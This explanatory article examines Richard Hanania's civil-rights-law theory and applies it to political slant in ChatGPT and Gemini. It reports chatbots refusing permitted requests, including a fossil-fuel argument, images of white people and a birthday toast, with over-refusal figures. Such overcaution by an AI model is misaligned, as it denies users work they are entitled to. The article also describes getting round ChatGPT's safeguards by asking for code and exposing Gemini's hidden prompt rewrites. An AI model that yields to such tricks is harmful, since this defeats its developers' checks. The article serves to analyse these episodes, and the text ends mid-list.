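# Richard Hanania on political bias in large language models

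## Hanania's theory that civil rights law shaped American institutions

Richard Hanania is an American political writer whose subjects include political slant in large language models (LLMs), the systems behind ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Developers train LLMs on vast amounts of text to predict and produce language. A model is slanted if its answers, refusals or choice of sources consistently lean towards one political side. Hanania has written about this slant only in scattered pieces, but he had already developed a theory of why large American organizations behave as they do on race and sex. His remarks on AI are hard to judge without knowing that theory.

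Hanania has a doctorate in political science from UCLA and a law degree from the University of Chicago, and he founded and runs a think tank, the Center for the Study of Partisanship and Ideology, according to *Terms of Engagement*, a podcast from Harvard's Ash Center. His book *The Origins of Woke* (2023) traces progressive norms in American institutions to civil rights law. He has since broken with the Trump movement, and his newest book, *Kakistocracy*, defends educated elites against populism. In *Thoughts on Being Profiled in The Atlantic* (July 2026), he welcomed the magazine's summary of his present view, which is that journalists and academics get some big things wrong, especially on race and gender, but follow professional norms that guide them towards the truth.

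In August 2023, HuffPost revealed that Hanania had written for white supremacist websites in the early 2010s under the name Richard Hoste. Hanania replied that he now found those beliefs repulsive. In *You don’t have to hand it to Richard Hanania*, Mathias (2026), the reporter who exposed him, doubts that he has changed, and critics consider that history when they judge his claims about race.

### From the statute to the personnel office

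The theory dates to Hanania's June 2021 essay *Woke Institutions is Just Civil Rights Law*. He defined wokeness as having three parts: a belief that disparities favoring whites over non-whites, or men over women, come from discrimination; limits on the speech of people who dispute this; and a bureaucracy to enforce both. He traced the belief to the legal doctrine of disparate impact and the speech limits to the law on hostile work environments. He argued that the bureaucracy developed because firms needed somebody to keep track of the other two.

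Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Hanania holds that most people at the time thought it would end only explicit discrimination. For *The Law that Banned Everything*, he interviewed Gail Heriot, a law professor and member of the US Commission on Civil Rights. She told him that shortly before the Act passed, an Illinois hearing officer had ruled against Motorola over a hiring test that more white than black applicants passed. The ruling alarmed senators, who added one clause to protect tests and another to limit the law to intentional discrimination.

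In 1971 the Supreme Court ruled against Duke Power, which had required a high school diploma and a general intelligence test without showing that either predicted job performance. The Court held that the Civil Rights Act also prohibits practices that are "fair in form but discriminatory in operation," unless the employer can show a business need, according to the opinion reproduced in Teaching American History's *Griggs v. Duke Power Company*. Under this doctrine, called disparate impact, a neutral practice can be unlawful if it disproportionately burdens a protected group without adequate justification.

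Suppose a firm hires by written test, and take the numbers from the EEOC's *Uniform Employee Selection Guidelines*, in which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the agency that enforces Title VII, explains rules that it and other federal agencies adopted in 1978. The firm hires 48 of 80 white applicants and 12 of 40 black applicants. The agencies compare the two rates:

(12 ÷ 40) ÷ (48 ÷ 80) = 30% ÷ 60% = 0.5

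They generally treat a ratio below four-fifths as a sign of adverse impact, so this firm has a problem, although nobody has yet shown that it broke the law. It can produce evidence that the test is valid for the job or drop the test. If it instead adjusted the result while keeping the total at 60 hires, it would need 18 black hires rather than 12 to meet the four-fifths threshold, but openly choosing people by race would itself invite a discrimination claim.

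An employer also cannot tell from the four-fifths ratio alone whether the agencies would find adverse impact. In another of the EEOC's examples, an employer rejects everyone with an arrest record, which leaves 90% of Hispanic applicants and 96% of white applicants eligible. The ratio is about 94%, but the agencies would still find adverse impact because the figures are national and Hispanic applicants are two and a half times as likely to be rejected. In a different example, they would overlook a ratio of 75% because a single different hire would have reversed the disparity. The rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations in 2024. A year later, according to a letter from Representative Bobby Scott to the EEOC's chair, the agency announced that it would end disparate-impact investigations.

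The same statute also came to restrict speech, though less directly. If colleagues bully workers of one race or sex until they leave, the employer has in effect discriminated, so courts hold employers liable for harassment "severe or pervasive" enough to create a hostile environment. Hanania relies on a 1997 analysis by the law professor Eugene Volokh, who observed that the standard does not distinguish slurs from political commentary, and that an employer's liability depends on the combined remarks of all its employees. A prudent employer will therefore ban even individual remarks that would create a hostile environment if enough people repeated them.

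The law prohibits less than such a ban does. After the blogger Scott Alexander reviewed the book in 2024, he published readers' responses, including one from a reader with expertise in California harassment cases who said it was untrue that one joke creates liability. This doesn't refute Volokh's point, which is about what a nervous employer will prohibit. Hanania's theory depends on firms forbidding more than courts punish.

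Firms worry about civil rights law because of the money at stake. Since 1991, workers who sue have been able to win punitive damages. Executive Order 11246, which President Johnson signed, required contractors with more than $10,000 of federal business to practice affirmative action. In 2019, Dollar General paid $6 million to settle an EEOC suit over criminal background checks that disproportionately excluded black applicants.

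In one of Hanania's more dramatic cases, a jury awarded $137 million to Owen Diaz, a black worker at a Tesla plant, and a judge cut the award to $15 million. Hanania repeated the company's statement that colleagues had used the slurs in a friendly manner. But Alexander, in *Book Review*, checked this and found a report of threats and of racist caricatures left at Diaz's desk, with testimony from two dozen former workers. Hanania stood by the case as an example of an absurdly large payout but regretted not giving a more balanced summary.

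Hanania argues that a firm cannot protect itself by following the rules, because almost any hiring criterion favors some group. Heriot gives the example of requiring a college degree, which disadvantages Baptists because Unitarians hold degrees at higher rates. She used to offer $10,000 to the favorite charity of anyone who could name a real job qualification with no disparate impact on any group. Hanania draws the political conclusion that if nearly everything is potentially illegal and the government cannot pursue everything, officials get to choose their targets.

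The agencies do have discretion, but this overstates how much they set out to use. Under the 1978 guidelines, they look first at the result of the whole hiring process. They generally leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the local labor force, and they require no proof of validity where they find no adverse impact.

Firms responded by hiring people to track the law. Hanania relies on the sociologists Frank Dobbin and Jack Sutton, who surveyed 279 organizations. Fewer than 30% had a personnel office in 1955, and 70% had one by 1985. None had an equal-employment or affirmative-action office in 1967, but 40% did by 1985. The growth of these specialized offices is better evidence for Hanania, since Dobbin and Sutton also link the general growth of personnel work to other kinds of regulation, such as rules on retirement benefits. They attribute much of the effect to the law's vagueness.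 They say that the French state more often issues direct orders, and that firms there spend far less effort guessing what officials want. Hanania adds that explicit racial quotas would have been easier to obey and would not have required a permanent department.

In the last step, the norms go beyond what any statute requires. Courts and regulators often judged a firm by "best practices," which in effect meant what its competitors were doing, so when one company adopted a training course, its rivals were afraid not to have one. Alexander summarizes the result as a ratchet in which every firm wants to be at least as woke as the typical firm, and because they cannot all be above average, the average keeps rising. In Quillette's *Where Does ‘Wokeness’ Come From?* (2023), an excerpt from the book, Hanania grants that no law obliges a company to blame sexism for the pay gap between men and women,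 but he argues that a company that expressed the opposite view could face serious consequences.

Hanania's example of a company that tried to act differently from others is Coinbase, a cryptocurrency firm that told employees in September 2020 to keep politics out of work. *The New York Times* then reported complaints from black staff, and later reported pay gaps by race and sex, quoting a lawyer who thought the company appeared to have a problem. The newspaper acknowledged that the pay figures did not control for experience or education. Hanania took the episode to show that a company can ignore critical press coverage, but not the regulators and judges who read it.

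### Whether the law is the cause

Alexander accepted much of this as a case against the law but rejected it as a history of wokeness. He reads the book as a long argument that civil rights law is bad, with a few pages on the claim that gives the book its title. The obvious problem with that claim is that Congress passed the main statutes in 1964 and 1991, whereas talk of privilege and white supremacy took off between about 2010 and 2015. The 1991 act also came too late to have started the 1990s dispute over political correctness, which is usually considered to have begun with *The Closing of the American Mind* in 1987.

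He had other objections that changing the dates would not resolve. If judges and officials stretched a limited statute into a sweeping one, they must already have held beliefs similar to those the statute supposedly produced. Gay and transgender people also won much of their public acceptance before civil rights law protected them (which, for transgender people, did not happen until 2020), so a central part of wokeness seems to have developed without its supposed cause.

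In a reply that Alexander reprinted, Hanania conceded that civil rights law does not directly explain why things became so heated in the 2010s. But he denied that the decade was the turning point people think it was, and called it "the culture catching up to law". The idea that tests are racist, he said, had been part of American life for decades. He also agreed that judges and officials had first acted for reasons outside the law. He wrote that the cultural core was guilt over the treatment of black Americans, and that the law determined what that guilt would mean in practice and which other groups would get the same legal treatment. If he had to explain in one sentence how society became woke, he would still choose civil rights law, though he admitted that the sentence would be massively incomplete.

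A lag of unspecified length could fit almost any date, so the reply needs evidence of how such lags work. Hanania's best evidence is the label "Asian American Pacific Islander." The Small Business Administration created the category in 1977, and by his reading of Google Books data, the phrase began to spread quickly in print only around 1989. That delay of about twelve years is well short of the forty or so between *Griggs* and the 2010s. Alexander doubts that even this label was widely adopted, since his own friends call themselves Asian, as do the student associations at Harvard, Yale and Princeton. In his 2021 essay, Hanania names the internet and social media as the proximate cause of the shift and says the law created the conditions for it.

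Other writers on the right and left give culture a larger role. The conservative activist Christopher Rufo, in *The Primacy of Culture*, describes a "both/and" scenario involving law and culture. The sociologist Musa al-Gharbi, in *The Cultural Contradictions of the Anti-Woke*, treats the recent episode as one of several "Great Awokenings," each of which met a backlash. A body of law that mostly accumulated does not easily explain these rises and falls. Even the broadly sympathetic reviewer in the Washington Examiner's *Reviewed* condemned the law's reach "regardless of whether" it was the sole cause.

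Hanania's theory holds up best as a narrower claim, that legal risk gave large employers a reason to set up departments that monitored speech and group disparities, and that those departments were already in place when the culture shifted. Title VII governs how employers treat applicants and staff, and a chatbot's reply to a customer is neither a hiring decision nor talk among colleagues. Applying the theory to an LLM feature such as OpenAI's content filters therefore assumes that habits formed in personnel work carried over into product design, which may be true but needs separate evidence.

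### Where slant can enter a language model

A political lean can enter a model through its training text, human ratings of its answers, written instructions and filters. Company staff direct the raters, write the instructions and set the filters, so a theory about corporate behavior might apply to any of these three. Most of the training text, however, comes from people who never worked for the company.

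Developers first train the model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of web pages, books and other documents. After each prediction, a program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual continuation more likely. The model picks up common opinions along with grammar. If most of the articles on the minimum wage favor raising it, the model becomes more likely to give answers that favor raising it, even if nobody at the company intended this.

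A model in that state continues text fluently but answers questions unreliably. So the company asks people to compare pairs of answers and mark the better one, then tunes the model towards the kind they prefer, often using a second model trained to predict their ratings. The raters have political preferences, and they also work from the company's guidelines. If those guidelines rank an evasive answer on a touchy subject above a blunt one, the tuning rewards evasion. Some developers use another AI model for part of this work, judging answers against written principles.

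Written instructions apply when someone uses the finished product. The company places text before the user's question, usually hidden from the user, with directions on tone, forbidden topics or which sources to trust. Staff can rewrite this text in minutes without retraining the model, and one sentence may change the answers to thousands of questions.

A content filter is a separate classifier that scores text for categories such as hate or violence and flags text that scores above a threshold. The company can run it on the user's question, the model's answer, or both. If the classifier scores an insult about one group above the threshold and the same insult about another group below it, users will see a warning only for the first, even if the underlying language model treats both alike.

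## ChatGPT's answer on race and crime in 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and users soon began posting answers that they considered politically slanted. In an early example, Hanania asked whether black people commit more crime than white people. According to Graham Hillard's *Machine politics* in the Washington Examiner, ChatGPT replied that crime is a complex issue that "should not be oversimplified or reduced to stereotypes." Hillard called this dodging the question.

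Part of the question is descriptive, and official statistics partly answer it. The FBI collects arrest counts from police departments, and the Bureau of Justice Statistics surveys households about crimes against them, including the offender's apparent race. Both show that black Americans account for a larger share of serious violent crime than of the population. Neither source measures all crime, because arrests depend partly on where police patrol and a survey of victims cannot cover murder.

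A group's share of arrests is also different from its arrest rate. In a study described in Stanford Law School's *How Social Media Posts Shape Our Perceptions About Crime*, black suspects made up 20% of arrests at the average police agency, but that figure means little unless the racial makeup of each agency's area is known. The same agencies described black suspects in 32% of their Facebook posts on race and crime, so someone who followed the posts would overestimate even the black share of arrests.

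In the sentence that Hillard quotes, ChatGPT touches on the causal question of why crime rates differ between groups and the moral question of what anyone may conclude about an individual from a group average. The sentence does not answer the descriptive question that Hanania had asked. ChatGPT could have given the figures, explained their limits and still warned against stereotypes.

### Brian Chau's explanation

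Brian Chau, a mathematician and software engineer, discussed Hanania's example in UnHerd on December 20, 2022. He accepted that left-leaning training text might explain some of ChatGPT's answers, as the New Zealand researcher David Rozado had suggested. But he argued that OpenAI also had explicit policies that kept the chatbot from stating politically inconvenient facts. He said these policies were part of the company's content filter, and he attributed the filter to discrimination law, citing Hanania's model of how that law distorts corporate incentives.

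Hanania provided the example and the theory of corporate behavior, and Chau applied them to AI. Hanania's own reaction at the time was about existential risk. In *Links and Best of Twitter, 12/9*, Hanania (2022) wrote that the release had made him realize how many smart people think "we're all doomed before long," and that he was considering dropping everything else to work on the subject. He later interviewed Chau, whom he calls a friend. The notes for *The Threat of AI Regulation with Brian Chau* (Hanania, 2024) list the alignment problem and the danger of regulating AI to a halt, but not civil rights law.

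Chau refers to Hanania's "questions" in the plural, so Hanania may have posted a comparison, but neither Chau nor Hillard describes one. A comparison would be much better evidence than a single reply. If ChatGPT had readily agreed that men commit more crime than women but refused to compare black and white people, its caution would look selective. The blogger behind Outside the Beltway asked the same question about women and then about men, got quite different answers, and attributed the difference to ideology. But OpenAI (2022) acknowledged at the launch that ChatGPT could respond differently to a slight rewording, or to the same prompt on a second attempt, so one pair of answers is also weak evidence.

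### How the filter worked

Markov, Zhang and colleagues, who designed the filter, describe it in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (2022). They first chose five broad categories of content to detect (sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment) and added three severe subcategories, such as hateful threats. Paid annotators labeled samples of text following written instructions. The designers then trained a small relative of OpenAI's GPT models to predict those labels.

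The trained classifier gives each new text a separate score from 0 to 1 for each category, and a score above the threshold triggers a flag. It applies patterns it learned from the labeled examples in training, and some of those patterns were wrong. Chau describes the process as comparing a text with the examples, but the classifier does not look them up.

An early version, for instance, classified the phrase "black women." by itself as hateful with high confidence. The designers also found that the filter could flag "all immigrants." alone, possibly because 17 of the 21 training examples containing the phrase were hateful. The classifier had learned to react to mentions of a group even when they weren't abusive.

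To correct this, the designers wrote sentence templates such as "[subject] is selfish." They labeled the sentence hateful when the subject was a group, such as Latinos, and safe when it was an object, such as a black blanket. They meant the contrast to teach the filter that neither a group's name nor a negative word is enough by itself to make a sentence hateful. After they added 69,000 synthetic examples, the filter's score rose from 0.417 to 0.551, where 1 is perfect, on a measure of how well it catches hateful text and avoids false alarms.

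Chau quotes the passage about templates as evidence that the filter suppresses facts about groups. His quotation begins with "We mitigate the issue" and omits the preceding sentences, which explain that the issue was bias against certain groups and give the example of "black women." The designers wrote the templates largely to stop the filter from treating harmless mentions of a group as hate.

Still, Chau has a point about the side effects. The designers labeled every sentence calling a group selfish as hateful, regardless of the evidence, and Chau notes that the World Values Survey found national differences in how self-interested people say they are. OpenAI's categories permit a "neutral statement referring to group identity" and forbid "derogatory stereotypes." An annotator could put a comparison of crime rates under either heading. Markov and colleagues admit that such judgments are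 subjective, and cite research in which feminist and anti-racist activists systematically disagreed with crowd workers about what counts as hate speech.

### Where the reply came from

The filter could not have written the reply to Hanania's question, even if it had flagged the question. Markov and colleagues state that their model can only compute scores, not generate text. At the launch, OpenAI used it to warn users or block content. The language model wrote the sentence about stereotypes, so its training is the likelier source. The filter might have had an earlier influence, because developers can use classifiers to remove text from training data, but its designers do not say that OpenAI did this for ChatGPT.

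OpenAI tuned ChatGPT on its trainers' sample conversations and their rankings of alternative answers. In its launch post, OpenAI said that training a model to be more cautious makes it decline some questions it could answer correctly, a side effect that closely fits Hanania's example.

OpenAI conceded in *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023) that many complaints about bias had been valid. It said that its guidelines for ChatGPT's trainers prohibited favoring any political group, and that any biases that emerged anyway were "bugs, not features." Kopytoff (2023) reported in *'I can't answer that'* that the guidelines dated from July 2022 and that OpenAI had updated them in December. On a subject like racism, ChatGPT was supposed to present other people's viewpoints and not "judge one group as good or bad," but the guidelines generally allowed factual responses, so a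 plain answer to Hanania could have complied with them.

ChatGPT's behavior did not always match the guidelines. Hillard reports that it refused to write the commentator Alex Epstein a ten-paragraph argument for using more fossil fuels, saying this went against its programming. The guidelines OpenAI published in February permit "an argument for using more fossil fuels." Either the model had become more cautious than the company intended, or the company changed the rule after people complained. Civil rights law has no obvious connection to that refusal, so general overcaution is a simpler explanation of both cases.

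### Whether discrimination law explains the rules

Chau offers two pieces of evidence for the legal explanation. He looked up the filter's designers and found no overt partisans (one was interested in effective altruism, and another had been a McKinsey consultant), so he inferred that outside laws and organizations were driving the filter. He also quotes a paper, co-written by someone who worked at OpenAI, that calls the legal concept of protected classes "a useful initial framework" for thinking about some biases in language models.

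The first inference does not account for commercial motives, which would have given a company good reason to build a cautious chatbot even if it had no fear of discrimination suits. Markov and colleagues say that customers may want control over content to "reduce brand risk." USA Today's *Is ChatGPT 'woke'?* (2023) adds that OpenAI wanted to avoid a repeat of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and shut down after it began producing racial slurs. In Marginal Revolution's *What are the politics of ChatGPT?* (2022), the economist Tyler Cowen called the system "controversy minimizing," which he attributed partly to commercial reasons, and thought any bias might lie in the training data.

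The quotation about protected classes is better evidence, but only for the weaker claim that AI researchers borrowed a list of groups from the law. It doesn't show that they expected anyone to sue. The filter's designers refer to American law in their category definitions only to identify sexual acts that would be illegal, and they define hate without mentioning any statute.

If the law did shape the filter, the filter should protect roughly the same groups as the law does. Rozado (2023), in *Danger in the Machine*, tested this indirectly in January 2023. He combined 356 negative adjectives with 19 sentence templates to make 6,764 insults about each group, then ran them through OpenAI's filter. Insults to women scored higher for hate than identical insults to men, and insults to black people scored higher than identical insults to white people. Insults about Democrats also scored higher than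 insults about Republicans, but party accounted for about 2% of the variation in scores, compared with about 8% for sex.

The text of Title VII protects men as fully as women and white workers as fully as black ones. Federal employment law also protects older workers, yet Rozado found that the filter did little for the elderly. The law generally does not protect members of either political party. Hanania would presumably answer that enforcement has never been as even-handed as the text, and that companies follow the enforcement. That could explain the results on race and sex, but it does not explain the gap between the parties. The politics of the training text or of the annotators is a simpler explanation for that gap.

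Chau's strongest claim is that discrimination law makes it "illegal to state true scientific findings." Employment law does not govern what a chatbot tells the public, so any influence on its answers has to be indirect.

Workplace use is one way discrimination law could have influenced the answer. Employers are liable for hostile work environments, so a firm that gives its staff a chatbot would prefer one that never insults a racial group, and a developer that hopes to sell to such firms has reason to build one. In 2022, though, ChatGPT was a free research preview for the public, so this motive would have concerned future customers. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the published rules for its models, listed protecting the company from "legal and reputational harm" among its goals, which confirms a general legal motive but does not connect it to discrimination law.

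The law applies much more directly when an employer or lender uses AI to make decisions about people. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *When Machines Discriminate* (2026) argues that the doctrine of disparate impact also covers automated decision systems. Hillard describes a similar rule for credit. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told lenders that they must explain why they turned an applicant down, even if a complex algorithm made the decision. Rules like these give companies a reason to check whom a system rejects, but no reason to withhold crime statistics from the public. Many legal scholars worry that the law is too weak here. Banks (2026) argues that current doctrine is poorly equipped to deal with AI that reinforces group inequalities.

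Staff habits are the most plausible route and the hardest to document. People who have spent their careers in companies with diversity training and harassment policies may apply the same sense of what is acceptable to say when they work in trust and safety, where they decide what a product may produce. This is close to the narrower version of Hanania's theory, and the borrowed list of protected classes fits it. Confirming it would take internal documents or testimony from the people who wrote the rules, and Chau had neither.

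Later events give the legal explanation little support. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* reported that OpenAI loosened its rules in February 2025 so that ChatGPT could engage with more controversial topics. President Trump did not sign his order against disparate impact until April, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Trump Administration's War on DEI Will Enable AI-Powered Job Discrimination*, though OpenAI may have expected the order.

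### Whether the answer was typical

In the same weeks, other users got ChatGPT to produce prejudiced output. The Intercept (2022) described a test by the researcher Steven Piantadosi, who asked for a program to determine whether a person should be tortured. ChatGPT wrote code that approved torture if the person came from North Korea, Syria or Iran. Its safeguards were inconsistent, and users could get around them by asking for code.

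To look for a general tendency, Rozado gave 15 political orientation quizzes to the January 9, 2023 version of ChatGPT. Fourteen classified it as left-leaning and one as moderate, and he got similar results when he repeated them. ChatGPT favored a minimum wage, higher taxes on the wealthy, legal marijuana and more immigration. Most of these positions have little to do with civil rights law, so even if Chau were right about race, he would have explained only part of the slant.

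Rozado also showed that tuning can easily change a model's politics. He trained a model closely related to ChatGPT on 354 right-leaning answers to test questions and 224 longer ones, plus reworded versions of the questions, for less than $300 in computing costs. The resulting model consistently gave right-leaning answers on quizzes not used in training. This shows that a fairly small set of examples could have caused ChatGPT's original lean, though it doesn't prove that OpenAI's raters caused it.

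Quizzes may exaggerate how often a model takes sides in ordinary use. In August 2023 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor asked ChatGPT for its opinion on 62 political statements and reported the results in AI as Normal Technology's *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?* The newer GPT-4 declined 52 times (84%) and answered directly only 5 times. GPT-3.5, which most people were using because it was free, declined 33 times (53%) and answered directly 24 times. When they had to choose from a list of options, both models answered directly about 80% of the time.

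Narayanan and Kapoor were criticizing a different study, which had tested an older model that was not in ChatGPT at the time. Rozado had used ChatGPT, so that objection does not apply to his work. Their objection about format partly does, because a quiz can be scored only if the model answers. The two results are also seven months apart, and OpenAI has since replaced all the models involved. The results are compatible because ChatGPT in 2023 could lean left when it gave an opinion and still decline to give one most of the time.

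Neither result settles Hanania's complaint, because he had asked ChatGPT for a fact. Narayanan and Kapoor think that chatbots should not express political opinions, so they usually count a refusal as a success, while Hanania was complaining about one. They do warn that chatbots could narrow the range of acceptable speech by telling millions of users that some topics are off limits. To find out whether ChatGPT refused selectively in 2022, somebody would have had to ask it matched factual questions about many groups, repeat each one several times and compare how often it refused.

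## Google Gemini's images in 2024 and the two meanings of AI safety

In early February 2024, Google gave Gemini, its rival to ChatGPT, the ability to make images of people. By the third week of February, users on X were posting its pictures of non-white popes, Vikings and American founding fathers. According to Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures*, a request for German soldiers from the 1930s could produce a group with no white men.

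Gemini also refused some requests to draw white people. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected examples in *The Gemini Incident Continues* (2024). In one, Gemini declined to draw a white drill rapper because the music had its roots in specific communities. It did draw a female drill rapper holding a Glock.

The New York Post put the pictures on its cover, and House Republicans shared the cover with the caption "Joe Biden's America." On February 22 Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people. Michigan Public (2024) reported that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, then promised "structural changes" and better launch procedures.

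Prabhakar Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, explained the errors in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. He wrote that staff had tuned the feature to show a range of people because users worldwide might ask for a football player or someone walking a dog, but had not allowed for requests where a range was clearly wrong. He added that the model had become far more cautious than they intended and had started refusing harmless requests. Raghavan said that anyone who asked for "a white veterinarian with a dog" should get an image of that.

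### How the soldiers came about

Gemini rewrote users' requests before drawing them. If a user typed "a German soldier in 1943," a language model wrote a fuller description for a separate image model, Google's Imagen 2. Because Google had instructed the language model to vary the people, it added a word such as "Black" or "Asian." The image model received only the fuller description. It had learned from captioned pictures what German uniforms and black men look like, and it could combine the two without having seen them together, just as it could draw an astronaut on a horse. Neither model checked whether the combination made historical sense.

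Users found that they could see the words Gemini added to a request by ending it with the phrase "with a sign that says." The added words then appeared on a sign in the image, so a medieval English king might hold one reading "black african."

Companies rewrite requests like this because image models tend to draw whatever was most common in their training pictures. Platformer quotes John Herrman of New York magazine as saying that Midjourney, an early image generator, responded to the word "woman" with a pouting, slightly sexualized portrait of a white person. Varying the race of a dog walker does no harm, since the user has left it open, but doing the same for a soldier in Hitler's army contradicts the request.

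Mowshowitz proposed a simple fix. Before adding a trait, the system would query the language model for how often to expect that trait in the setting, and adjust the picture accordingly. He thought that he and one engineer could get this working about 99% of the time in a day.

Hanania does not appear to have written about Gemini's images when they came out. Two years later, in a column for UnHerd, he recalled that Google had told the model to add diversity and that Gemini became a laughing stock (Hanania, 2026). He took the episode as evidence that an AI "goes haywire" when someone tries to program a political bias into it. He did not mention civil rights law in the column.

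The way the images were made only partly supports his argument. Imagen 2 drew a black soldier because the description it received called for one. The statistician Nate Silver wrote at the time that Gemini was "behaving exactly as instructed." If Google had applied its rule only to requests that left race open, it could have kept its preference for diverse pictures and probably escaped the ridicule. The episode is good evidence that a crude political rule fails conspicuously, but much weaker evidence that a subtle one would.

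### Law, company culture or a clumsy fix

Hanania has not applied his legal theory to Gemini, but it would predict that Google's caution would center on traits the law protects, such as race and sex, that other large American companies would behave similarly, and that the behavior would last until the law or its enforcement changed. Gemini's pictures fit the first prediction. OpenAI's image generator, DALL-E 3, fits the second, since it also added race and gender to users' requests. The third fails because Google retreated within days while the law stayed the same. A company afraid of discrimination claims also had little reason to refuse pictures of white people, unless it expected uneven enforcement.

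Platformer mentions a different legal fear, that Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, probably does not cover what a chatbot produces. That would make any company nervous about its chatbot's output, but it doesn't explain why the nervousness took this political form.

Brian Chau had earlier blamed discrimination law for ChatGPT's answers. In From the New World's *Google Gemini’s Woke Catechism*, he argues that Google's general technical paper on Gemini ties the groups in its bias tests to President Biden's executive order on AI, and he infers that the order probably contributed to the slant. Even if he reads the paper correctly, it covers how Google trained and tested the language model, whereas the soldiers came from a rule for rewriting image requests. The timing also weakens his argument, because OpenAI released DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT, with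 its diversity edits, in October 2023, before Biden signed the order on the 30th.

Chau also treats scores near 99% on tests for stereotyping as a sign of "near total ideological conformity." In the passage he quotes, Google's researchers cite those scores as a reason to develop new tests, because the old ones had become too easy for capable models.

Other critics focused on the people who worked at Google. Brown (2024), in *The Great Black Pope and Asian Nazi Debacle of 2024*, wrote that the uproar "wasn't really about AI at all, but the humans who create it." Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, had first accused Google of distorting history out of timidity, to avoid bad press. He changed his mind after seeing Gemini's written answers. It would not help promote meat, write a brief about fossil fuels or help sell a goldfish, and it gave no clear answer on whether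 Hitler or the repeal of net neutrality had caused more harm. Thompson blamed Google's culture instead, reasoning that a timid company would not express such opinions.

Thompson compared Google with Microsoft, whose staff once paraded a mock hearse for the iPhone around their campus while they were losing the phone market. Years of dominance had kept them from learning that their assumptions were wrong. He thinks Google's search monopoly did the same for employees who felt entitled to tell users what to believe, and he wanted Google to remove them and the managers who had let them run amok, "up to and including" Pichai.

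If Thompson is right, the slant should run the same way on subjects that share no legal risk, and staff should have noticed nothing odd before the launch. Gemini's written answers fit the first prediction fairly well. Mowshowitz looked for pairs of mirror-image requests and found that Gemini gave advice on earning money from the cryptocurrency Ethereum but not on mining Bitcoin. It would also argue that rights come from a social contract but not that they come from God. A model that was only cautious would have refused both requests in each pair.

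However, these examples are screenshots that people shared because they were outrageous, and others could not reproduce some of them. Gemini refused to write one user a birthday toast to Jeff Bezos but wrote one for Mowshowitz, though Google was patching the model in the meantime, so the first refusal may have been real. Thompson's evidence from inside the company is a leaked video of executives lamenting the 2016 election, which doesn't show how anyone tuned Gemini. OpenAI also rewrote image requests, so a culture peculiar to Google cannot be the whole explanation.

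If Raghavan is right that Google's correction overshot, we would expect Gemini to add diversity even where the result embarrassed everyone, including people who value diversity. The soldiers are the best evidence for his account, because hardly anyone at Google can have wanted black Nazis. The New York Times covered the pictures as an offense against people of color, as Mowshowitz notes with some scorn. Google was hurrying to catch up with OpenAI. Dave Willner, OpenAI's former head of trust and safety, told Platformer that the intervention "wasn't exactly elegant" and that Google's staff probably lacked the resources to do it properly in the time available.

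A clumsy fix therefore best explains the soldiers. It does not explain why Gemini refused explicit requests to draw white people, or why its written answers leaned left. Culture fits those better, and it also helps explain why nobody stopped the launch, since a few minutes of testing should have revealed the problems. Discrimination law may have shaped that culture over decades, as the narrower version of Hanania's theory holds, but the law isn't needed to explain the facts about Gemini.

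### Whether AI safety is content politics

Jack Krawczyk, Google's product lead for Gemini, told users that further tuning for historical contexts was part of "the alignment process." He meant getting a product to behave as the company wants. Researchers who worry about far more capable systems use "alignment" to mean preventing those systems from acting against human wishes. "AI safety" can likewise mean preventing either offensive output or catastrophe.

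Some critics conclude that the two meanings of AI safety belong to one political project. In late 2022 the investor Marc Andreessen wrote that AI regulation, AI ethics, AI safety and AI censorship are "the same thing," as quoted by a commenter on the blog Assistant Village Idiot (2023). Hanania does not seem to have made this claim himself, though he was planning a podcast with Andreessen that month about the television series *The Shield*.

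Hanania comes closest to this subject when writing about AI ethics. In *Understanding the Tech Right*, he describes the computer scientist Timnit Gebru as someone "whose whole career is to make sure AI doesn't say anything politically incorrect." That is unfair to Gebru, who is also known for showing that commercial face-analysis software made far more errors on dark-skinned women than on light-skinned men, which is a complaint about accuracy. But in the same essay Hanania sees "nothing inherently right wing about worrying about existential risk," and he mocks academics who think it racist to care about human extinction instead of racism. So he treats policing offensive speech and preventing catastrophe as separate concerns, and he is hostile only to the first.

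Many safety researchers want the same separation. A commenter on the EA Forum post *Public facing censorship is safety theater* warned of a "potentially dangerous mismatch" in which researchers think they are reducing the risk of extinction while the public thinks they are automating partisan censorship. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first to argue that advanced AI could kill everyone, gave up on the term "AI safety." He complained that companies had also taken over "alignment" to mean "systems that scold users," and half-jokingly proposed "AI notkilleveryoneism" instead.

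People who fear losing control of AI have good reason to distinguish that danger from biased or offensive output. Google could see what was wrong with Gemini's pictures and switch the feature off within days. They fear a system that behaves well only while its developers are watching, or that can no longer be switched off. Removing every slur and stereotype from such a system's output would not make it easier to control, and a rude chatbot may be fully controllable.

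Mowshowitz accepts the distinction but still thinks the episode matters for catastrophic risk. Google, a company known for its caution, released a product that misbehaved on ordinary requests because its staff either had not noticed the problem or did not mind it. In his view, any plan for controlling powerful AI has to assume that developers will make mistakes this stupid. He also accuses effective accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible, of deliberately confusing the two kinds of safety, though he says the confusion is older than their movement.

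### Hanania's estimate of extinction risk

In December 2022, ChatGPT made Hanania consider working on catastrophic AI risk full time, but he later became calmer about it. In *AI Doomerism as Science Fiction*, he says that he finds the arguments for doom somewhat compelling but has long suspected that they are wrong. He reasons that the skeptics need only one of their arguments to be correct, so several weak arguments can together make a strong case.

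He lists eight, with probabilities that he admits he made up. He gives 35% each to the ideas that AI research will stagnate and that people misunderstand what intelligence is. Alignment turning out to be easy gets 30%. He puts 25% on strongly diminishing returns to intelligence and 25% on AI seeking power only if somebody programs it to. The last three get 10% each: that AI will be benevolent, that it will find humans worth negotiating with, and that several AIs will keep one another in check. The people he calls doomers are right only if all eight arguments fail:

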